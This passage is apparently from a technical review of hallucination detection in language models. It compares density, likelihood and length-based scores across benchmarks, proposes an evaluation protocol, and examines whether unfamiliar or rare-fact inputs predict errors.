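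No score was reliable on every task. For a given model, Kendall's τ between score rankings on different tasks averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, so a score's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. Rankings changed less between models on the same task. The average τ was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal.

MSP, the simplest likelihood score, also correlated strongly with two more elaborate ones, claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP, which adjusts MSP for disagreement among samples. The rank correlations among the three were all at least 0.78, so a developer who already computes MSP would often get a similar ranking from the other two, which take more compute.

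### How length distorts the comparison

Output length predicted hallucination well on RAGTruth because longer answers have more opportunities to include an unsupported detail. With Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest fifth. When Agnimo and colleagues compared answers within each fifth, length did little better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

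Length also affects the two likelihood scores differently. Their definitions give

$$-\log P(y\mid x) = T\log\mathrm{PPL}$$

so if all answers had the same number of tokens $T$, MSP and perplexity would rank them identically. Any difference between their rankings comes from length. In several tests the difference was enormous:

| Test | Measure | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NonExistentRefusal, Llama 2 13B | AUROC | 0.76 | 0.25 |
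| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | AUROC | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| PubMedQA, Gemma 2 9B | PRR (ROUGE-L) | −0.526 | 0.557 |
| MedQUAD, Gemma 2 9B | PRR (ROUGE-L) | −0.389 | 0.757 |

In the first pair of tests, longer answers tended to be worse, which favours MSP because it penalizes length. On the two medical datasets, longer answers tended to score higher, probably because ROUGE-L rewards overlap with a reference text and a longer answer can cover more of a long reference. MSP's length penalty is a disadvantage there, so no single correction for length would suit both cases.

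For Mistral 7B, MSP's result on RAGTruth did not come from length alone, since its AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 within every length quintile. For both Llama models, its AUROC within quintiles fell to near or below chance, so most of its apparent accuracy came from length.

A density score on averaged vectors has the opposite bias, because averaging over more tokens reduces random variation. Suppose the tokens' hidden states are independent, every reference answer has 100 tokens, and the vectors have 4,096 dimensions. A new 100-token answer then has an MD of about 4,096. The average is 8,192 for 50-token answers and 2,048 for 200-token answers, so longer answers look more typical, however many mistakes they contain.

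This could explain the reversed ranking on RAGTruth, where longer answers are more likely to contain hallucinations. The results across models are consistent with this explanation. With Mistral 7B, length had an AUROC of 0.70 and MD had 0.24. With Llama 2 7B, length was less informative (0.60) and MD was less reversed (0.33). Comparing MD among answers of equal length would be a better test. On LongWiki, length had an AUROC of 0.49, so it cannot explain why MD scored only 0.40 there.

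Reversing MD's sign on RAGTruth would raise its AUROC from 0.27 to 0.73, higher than the best average for any score in the benchmark. But a developer would need labelled answers to know that the sign should be reversed, and the correct sign varies between models. On NonExistentRefusal, MD had an AUROC of 0.26 with Mistral 7B, 0.18 with Llama 2 7B, and about 0.61 with Llama 2 13B (inferred from the three-model average). Reversing the sign for all three models would lower the AUROC with Llama 2 13B to about 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

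### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The contradiction between the studies is smaller than it looks, because they tested different scores:

| | Vashurin and colleagues | Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues | Agnimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral 7B, Stable LM 2 12B | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B |
| Vectors in the main density score | Averaged over the output | One per token, all layers | Averaged |
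| Graded answers used | None | 408 to 5,000 per dataset | None |
| What counts as good | Similarity to a reference, or accuracy | Similarity to a reference, or accuracy | Absence of hallucination, or a related standard |
| Result for density scores | Near zero | Best average rank, combined with likelihood | At or below chance |

Averaged vectors also failed on most datasets in the 2025 study, which used newer models than the other two, so the results for them are consistent across all three studies. The 2026 benchmark did not include SATRMD, so its results are not evidence against that method.

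Labels can determine which answers the density is fitted to, as well as being used in the final regression. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues fitted their densities only to answers that passed a quality check, which matters greatly when a model usually fails. In the 2026 benchmark, 88% of the graded PreciseWikiQA answers were wrong, and on NonExistentRefusal the models correctly rejected the false premise only 9% of the time. If a developer fits a density to such answers without grading them, the correct refusals will look unusual and the score will flag them.

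Quality measures are another source of disagreement. LongWiki scores both accuracy and quantity, and an answer gets full marks for quantity only if it has at least 32 supported claims. An answer with ten claims, all true, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/32, which gives an F1 of 0.48. Agnimo and colleagues count any score below 0.5 as an error when computing the AUROC, so this answer counts as an error even though it contains no hallucination. Llama 2 13B had a larger share of supported claims than the 7B version (42% against 37%), but more of its answers counted as errors (1,729 against 1,480) because it made fewer claims per answer.

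Even PRRs that use the same quality measure may not be comparable across papers. Agnimo and colleagues average over all rejection rates from 0 to 1, while Vashurin and colleagues label the PRRs in their detailed tables "50%", apparently because they stop after rejecting half the outputs. A difference of a few hundredths between the studies may reflect only the different ranges of rejection rates.

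### A protocol for a fair comparison

A developer deciding whether to add a density score can avoid most of these problems with a modest test on the product's own data:

1. **Collect answers from the model that will run in the product.** Use its real prompts and decoding settings, and split the prompts into sets for fitting, tuning and testing. All answers to the same prompt belong in the same set, as in the 2026 benchmark.

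2. **Grade the answers against the standard that matters.** If the aim is to catch unsupported claims, word overlap with a reference is a poor substitute. A language model can do most of the grading, but people should check a sample. Vashurin and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on 97 to 275 claims per model and found an accuracy of 98% for English and 89% for Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

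3. **Include output length as a competitor.** Test both directions, since longer answers may be better or worse. Then compare all the scores again within narrow length bands. A score that works only across bands is mostly an expensive way to count tokens.

4. **Test MSP and perplexity, and at least one sampling method.** Report the number of samples and the extra running time. A degree-matrix score is a reasonable choice for longer outputs, and semantic entropy makes the results easier to compare with published work.

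5. **Test the density score without and with supervision.** Include averaged vectors and token-level distances, and choose the layer and the quality cut-off on the tuning set only.

6. **Give the same labels to simpler methods.** One should be a classifier on the hidden states, such as logistic regression. Another should be a regression that uses only likelihood and length. If the density score improves the second regression when added as a further feature, it contributes something that cheaper scores lack. If the classifier plus likelihood does equally well, there is no need to fit a density.

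7. **Report each dataset, language and task separately.** Pooled results can reward a score for recognizing the dataset. A separate test on a dataset absent from training shows how much of a supervised score's advantage survives a change of task.

8. **Estimate the uncertainty of the differences.** Resample the test answers about 1,000 times and compute the difference between two scores on each resample, so that both face the same answers. The rarer class limits the precision. Llama 2 7B rejected the false premise in only 72 of 2,000 NonExistentRefusal answers, and the standard deviations of its AUROCs there were mostly 0.03 to 0.04, against about 0.01 on RAGTruth, where the classes were more balanced. A lead of 0.02 would mean little in the first case and might be real in the second.

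## Whether unfamiliar inputs predict hallucination

The poor results of plain density scores seem to conflict with a simple argument in their favour:

1. Models make more errors on subjects for which they had little training data.
2. Such subjects produce hidden states in sparse regions, far from most of the vectors that the model computes.
3. A hidden state in a sparse region is therefore a warning of an error.

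In their survey, Kang, Bakman and colleagues claim that a model is more likely to make things up when thin training data has left it without knowledge of the subject it has to write about. Nielsen and colleagues rely on the full argument that unfamiliar inputs predict hallucination when they describe hallucinations as anomalies. But they fit their density using labelled wrong answers, so its success doesn't test that argument.

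Even if the first two claims are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own. A density score measures how sparse a region is in the developer's reference data, not in the model's training data, and the two can differ, as with the chess question sent to the insurance assistant. Errors can also have causes other than sparse data, such as a misconception common in the training text, and those errors may occur in dense regions.

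### Translation under domain shift

Early evidence that models fail on inputs with little similar training data came from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English system on medical texts. They tested it on other medical texts and on four unfamiliar types of text: IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Human annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source. They found hallucinations in 1–2% of the translations of medical texts and 33–35% of the others.

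A shift detector would help here. In an equal mixture of medical and other sentences, with hallucination rates of 1% and 33%, a score that only separated medical from other sentences would detect hallucinations with an AUROC of about 0.78. But it would also flag every acceptable translation of a non-medical sentence, and those outnumber the hallucinations two to one.

In the same experiments, exposure bias also contributed to hallucination. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, when the system always continues a correct translation, and use, when it continues its own output, including any mistakes. To measure it, Wang and Sennrich replaced the correct translations of unfamiliar sentences with random medical sentences. After the first few tokens, the system assigned the random sentences about as much probability as the correct ones, so a translation that starts badly can easily continue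 badly. A training method that avoids exposure bias reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar texts from 33% to 26%.

The rate also depended on how the software searched for the best translation. It was 27% when the software kept only one candidate at each step, 33% with four, and 39% with fifty. The model and the inputs were the same each time, so an input density score would also have been the same.

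The hallucinated translations were often ordinary sentences. The system translated a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which is a normal sentence in a medicine leaflet. It might therefore score as typical under an output density fitted to medical translations. The decoder's states could still be unusual because they also depend on the source sentence, but Wang and Sennrich did not test this.

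A model may also have little training data for a whole language. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) tested several models, including the multilingual M2M family, and reports average hallucination rates above 10% for all the M2M models when translating to or from a language with little training data. A density score may not help much here, because a developer who serves speakers of such a language would naturally include it in the reference data. Its sentences would then look familiar even though the model translates them badly.

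### Rare facts

For question answering, the main early evidence comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They searched models' training data for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and above 55% when there were about 10,000.

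People who could see the relevant text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training data in all, and training a new model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

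Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents mentioning the subject alone or the answer alone. This is a difficulty for density scores because a person can be famous while a particular fact about them is rare, and an input score is computed from a prompt that contains only the person's name and the question.

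*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline in accuracy from well-known to obscure subjects, but also many errors about the best-known ones. GPT-4 correctly answered only 48% of general questions about the best-known group of subjects. Popularity alone was therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

Later models store far more rare facts, but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question placed at its end. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with page views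 as the measure of popularity:

| | Most popular fifth | Least popular fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Models still make more errors on rare facts, but the explanation has changed. For the strongest models tested, most errors on these facts were failures to retrieve something the model had stored. GPT-5 also recalled more of its stored facts when asked directly (82.9%) than when asked in reverse (74%). Whether a model fails therefore depends on how closely the question matches the way the fact appeared in training, as well as on how much text there was about the subject.

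Reasoning raised recall of rare facts by 20 points, but an input score can't reflect whether the reasoning succeeded, because it is computed from the prompt alone.

### Whether rare subjects have unusual hidden states

There is evidence that models err on rare facts, but those facts may not produce unusual hidden states. For example, "Where was Barack Obama born?" and "Where was Brenda Johnston born?" have the same form and share most of their tokens. If a developer averages the hidden states over the whole question, what the questions share dilutes the difference between the names. A density fitted to a broad range of prompts will probably score both as ordinary short questions.

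In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues came closest to testing whether unfamiliar inputs predict hallucination. They turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 incomplete sentences with fixed wording, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had two models complete them. They then blocked the attention from the subject's name and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. For example, a model might give "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. The other wrong answers, which they called unassociated, are mostly guesses about people and things the model has little information about.

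With Llama 3 8B, the mixture of answers changed greatly with the subject's popularity:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The hidden states also differed. Contrary to what the novelty argument predicts, those of unassociated hallucinations were bunched together, while those of correct answers were spread out. Cheang and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 25, the last-token states of correct answers had an average similarity to one another of about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. The proposed reason is that a well-known name adds specific information to the last token's state, while an obscure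 name adds little, so the state mostly reflects the wording that the sentences share.

As with the hateful tweets, this tightness lowers the Mahalanobis distances (MDs). If all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the similarities of 0.2 for correct answers and 0.5 for guesses correspond to total variances of about 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose a developer fits a density to the correct answers in 4,096 dimensions, and the guesses vary less by the same proportion in every direction. The correct answers have an average MD of 4,096, but the variation among the guesses contributes only 2,560 to theirs. The guesses would look more unusual on average only if their centre were far enough from that of the correct answers to add more than 1,536.

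The guesses formed a visibly separate cluster with its own centre, so MD might still rank them correctly. Cheang and colleagues used trained classifiers and did not fit a density. But if a developer fitted one to all the model's answers without grading them, about 60% of the reference vectors would be unassociated hallucinations, and many correct answers would look like outliers.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) helps explain why unfamiliar questions could lead to similar states and answers. It reports that a network's predictions often approach a constant as its inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction possible without using the input.

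Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar effect in Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were instead spread evenly over all four letters, the predictions approached an even spread. In a separate experiment with open questions, training the model to answer unfamiliar ones with "I don't know" made it give that answer more often on unfamiliar test questions.

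A default answer is a common one, so an output density is likely to rate it as typical. Kang, Wallace and colleagues also distinguish questions with unfamiliar content, which tend to lead to plausible false answers, from inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, which tend to lead to nonsense. A density score is much more likely to catch nonsense, as with the Russian question about Romania's capital.

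### Familiarity in a few directions

Models have internal signals of whether they recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found these signals with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They labelled basketball players, films, cities and songs as known if the model got at least two facts about them right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, a known-name direction was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name direction was active on the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

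When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question about unknown names, and it could be made to refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

The signal was strongest in the middle layers, where token-level distances also tend to work best. But a distance over the whole hidden state may dilute it. Suppose that unknown names shift the state by three standard deviations along one direction, that the other 4,095 directions carry no information, and that the developer fits the density to known names only:

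| Score | AUROC for unknown names |
|---|---|
| Position along the one direction | 0.98 |
| MD in 100 dimensions that include it | 0.67 |
| MD in all 4,096 dimensions | 0.53 |

The shift adds only 9 to MD, which ordinarily varies by about 91 between texts. If the reference data contain equal numbers of known and unknown names, the two groups lie equally far from the mean on opposite sides, so MD can't distinguish them, however large the shift.

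This would explain why density scores can perform near chance even when the hidden states contain a strong signal of familiarity. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Ferrando and colleagues did not compute density scores. If it is right, a classifier trained on known and unknown names would probably work better than a global distance.

A model can recognize a name and still answer incorrectly. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for directions that distinguished right from wrong answers, excluding questions the model refused. The best direction in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, it was most active in passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the unknown cause of a fire.

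### Errors on familiar material

Some errors occur on subjects that the model has plenty of information about. The associated hallucinations in the study by Cheang and colleagues are of this kind, and their hidden states largely overlapped with those of correct answers. These are the AUROCs for distinguishing each type of error from correct answers:

| Detector | Associated, Llama | Unassociated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Mistral |
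|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the last token's state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All three detectors recognized guesses about obscure subjects but did much worse on false associations about familiar ones ("associated errors"). Even a classifier trained on 1,000 examples of each kind had limited success with associated errors, so a density score fitted without labels is unlikely to detect them well. The sorting method may exaggerate this contrast, because it classed wrong answers as associated errors when they depended strongly on the subject, as correct answers do. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors with Llama, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often.

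In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model can answer. They selected questions the model consistently got right, put them in a slightly different setting, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated certain from uncertain answers, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure.

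These confident errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors in two different settings overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Simhi and colleagues chose the settings because they provoke errors, so the results don't show how common such errors are in normal use. They measured certainty with token probabilities and semantic entropy, not density. A density score might detect the child's message, but that message is the same for every question, so detecting it would not help identify which answers are wrong.

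Translation systems also hallucinate on familiar text. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-English system on two thirds of a dataset and studied its translations of clean sentences from the remaining third. Professional translators checked 3,415 translations that a range of detectors had flagged as suspicious, and found 294 hallucinations. In one, a complaint about the price of bus tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the city centre.

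Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that the average log-probability per token, which gives the same ranking as perplexity, was the best detector that needs no reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, which used the reference. They did not test a density score, but their result shows that likelihood can be the better signal when the input is familiar, which agrees with the pattern in the summarization experiments of Ren and colleagues.

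Two other findings make it less likely that these inputs were beyond the system's abilities. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins generated ten more translations of each flagged sentence, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and used a quality model to choose the best. This raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85%. The hallucinated sentences also contained long phrases that were frequent in the training data. One read "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which would be typical of hotel reviews.

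Errors can also come from the training data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) link some hallucinations to rare training examples, as the novelty argument would suggest. But they reproduced other kinds by adding specific patterns of noise to the training data. If a system has learned an error from bad examples, more such examples would make the error more likely and the accompanying hidden states more typical.

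Anomaly detection can still work if it measures something closely related to the failure. In *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a translation detached from its source should have an unusual pattern of attention to the source words. They compared these patterns using optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between positions. Without any labels, their detector outperformed earlier ones based on the translation model's own signals. It tests directly whether the output uses the source, whereas the distance of a whole hidden state also reflects topic, length and style.

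### Are wrong answers untypical at all?

Agnimo and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the failure of density scores. They suggest that hallucinated answers need not be atypical, since the same model writes them. Their benchmark did not test this, and they also mention the choice of layer, reference data and dimension reduction as possible causes.

By itself, the explanation shows only that errors can be typical. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, the wrong ones could all lie in sparse regions even though the same model wrote them. The explanation is much stronger when errors are common, as they are on the benchmark's short factual questions, because most of the model's typical answers must then be wrong.

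The errors in the other studies also fit this interpretation, because the model often writes plausible cities, stock phrases from medicine leaflets and default answers. However, none of these studies measured the density of the errors directly.

### How mixed sources can make a score look better

A score that cannot identify individual errors can still look useful when the test data come from several sources. For example, a test set might contain 100 answers to familiar questions, 20 of them wrong, and 100 answers to unfamiliar questions, 60 of them wrong. A density score might rank every unfamiliar question above every familiar one but order the questions within each group at random.

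With 80 wrong and 120 right answers, there are 9,600 pairs to compare:

| Wrong answer comes from | Right answer comes from | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pool | Familiar pool | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Familiar pool | Unfamiliar pool | 800 | 0 |
| Familiar pool | Familiar pool | 1,600 | 800 |
| Unfamiliar pool | Unfamiliar pool | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Total | | 9,600 | 6,800 |

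The overall AUROC is 0.71, but it is only 0.50 within each pool. The score does better than chance only on pairs with one example from each pool.

This can still be valuable if a system really receives such a mixture. Withholding answers to the unfamiliar half reduces the error rate from 40% to 20%, although it also withholds 40 right answers. The benefit depends on the mixture and on the error rates. If only 5% of the questions are unfamiliar, the AUROC falls to 0.56. With equal pools, the AUROC is 0.50 if the unfamiliar questions also have an error rate of 20%, and 0.40 if their error rate is only 10%. The last case, in which unfamiliar questions have the lower error rate, resembles the legal texts in the translation experiments of Ren and colleagues.

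The same effect explains much of the disagreement in the evidence about density scores. It could have improved the pooled results of Ren and colleagues, but the tasks of Agnimo and colleagues included no deliberate shift to detect. A score that predicted errors on those tasks at close to chance could still be excellent at detecting shift.

Other measures can benefit in the same way, as output length did on RAGTruth. In an equal mix of the least and most popular subjects that Cheang and colleagues studied, a score that only separated the two groups would detect errors with an AUROC of 0.79.

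### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test whether density scores detect errors or only differences between sources by keeping the form of the question fixed, varying how often the fact appears in the training data, and measuring errors separately within each frequency band. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) provides a suitable starting point with PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata facts, each with a measure of its subject's popularity.

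The test should use a single relation, such as place of birth, and one wording. A model with public training data would allow the researcher to count documents that mention both the person and the birthplace, which is a better measure than page views. Rare names also tend to break into more tokens, so names in different bands should have similar lengths. The researcher would then fit a density to correctly answered questions about frequent facts and calculate two AUROCs, one for distinguishing rare facts from frequent ones and one for detecting errors within each band:

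| Explanation | Rare against frequent facts | Errors within a band |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse regions mark errors | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| The score only recognizes rare subjects | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Rare subjects form a tight cluster near the reference mean | Below 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Familiarity lies in a few directions | About 0.5, but high for a trained classifier | About 0.5 |

The bands should be narrow, since a wide band would still mix rarer and more frequent facts. Each band also needs many questions. If only 5% of the answers in the rarest band are right, a sample of 2,000 contains 100 right answers, and an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03. Asking each question several times would help to exclude lucky guesses, which are a particular problem when the birthplace is a large city.

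The deletion method of Kandpal and colleagues would allow a stricter test. A researcher could train two copies of a model, one without the documents about certain facts, and fit a separate density to each copy's hidden states. Both copies would get the same questions about those facts, so any systematic difference in how unusual the questions look would come from the training data. If the copy trained without the documents was less accurate, but the questions did not fall at a more unusual percentile under its density, the lack of data would be causing errors without moving the hidden states into sparse regions.
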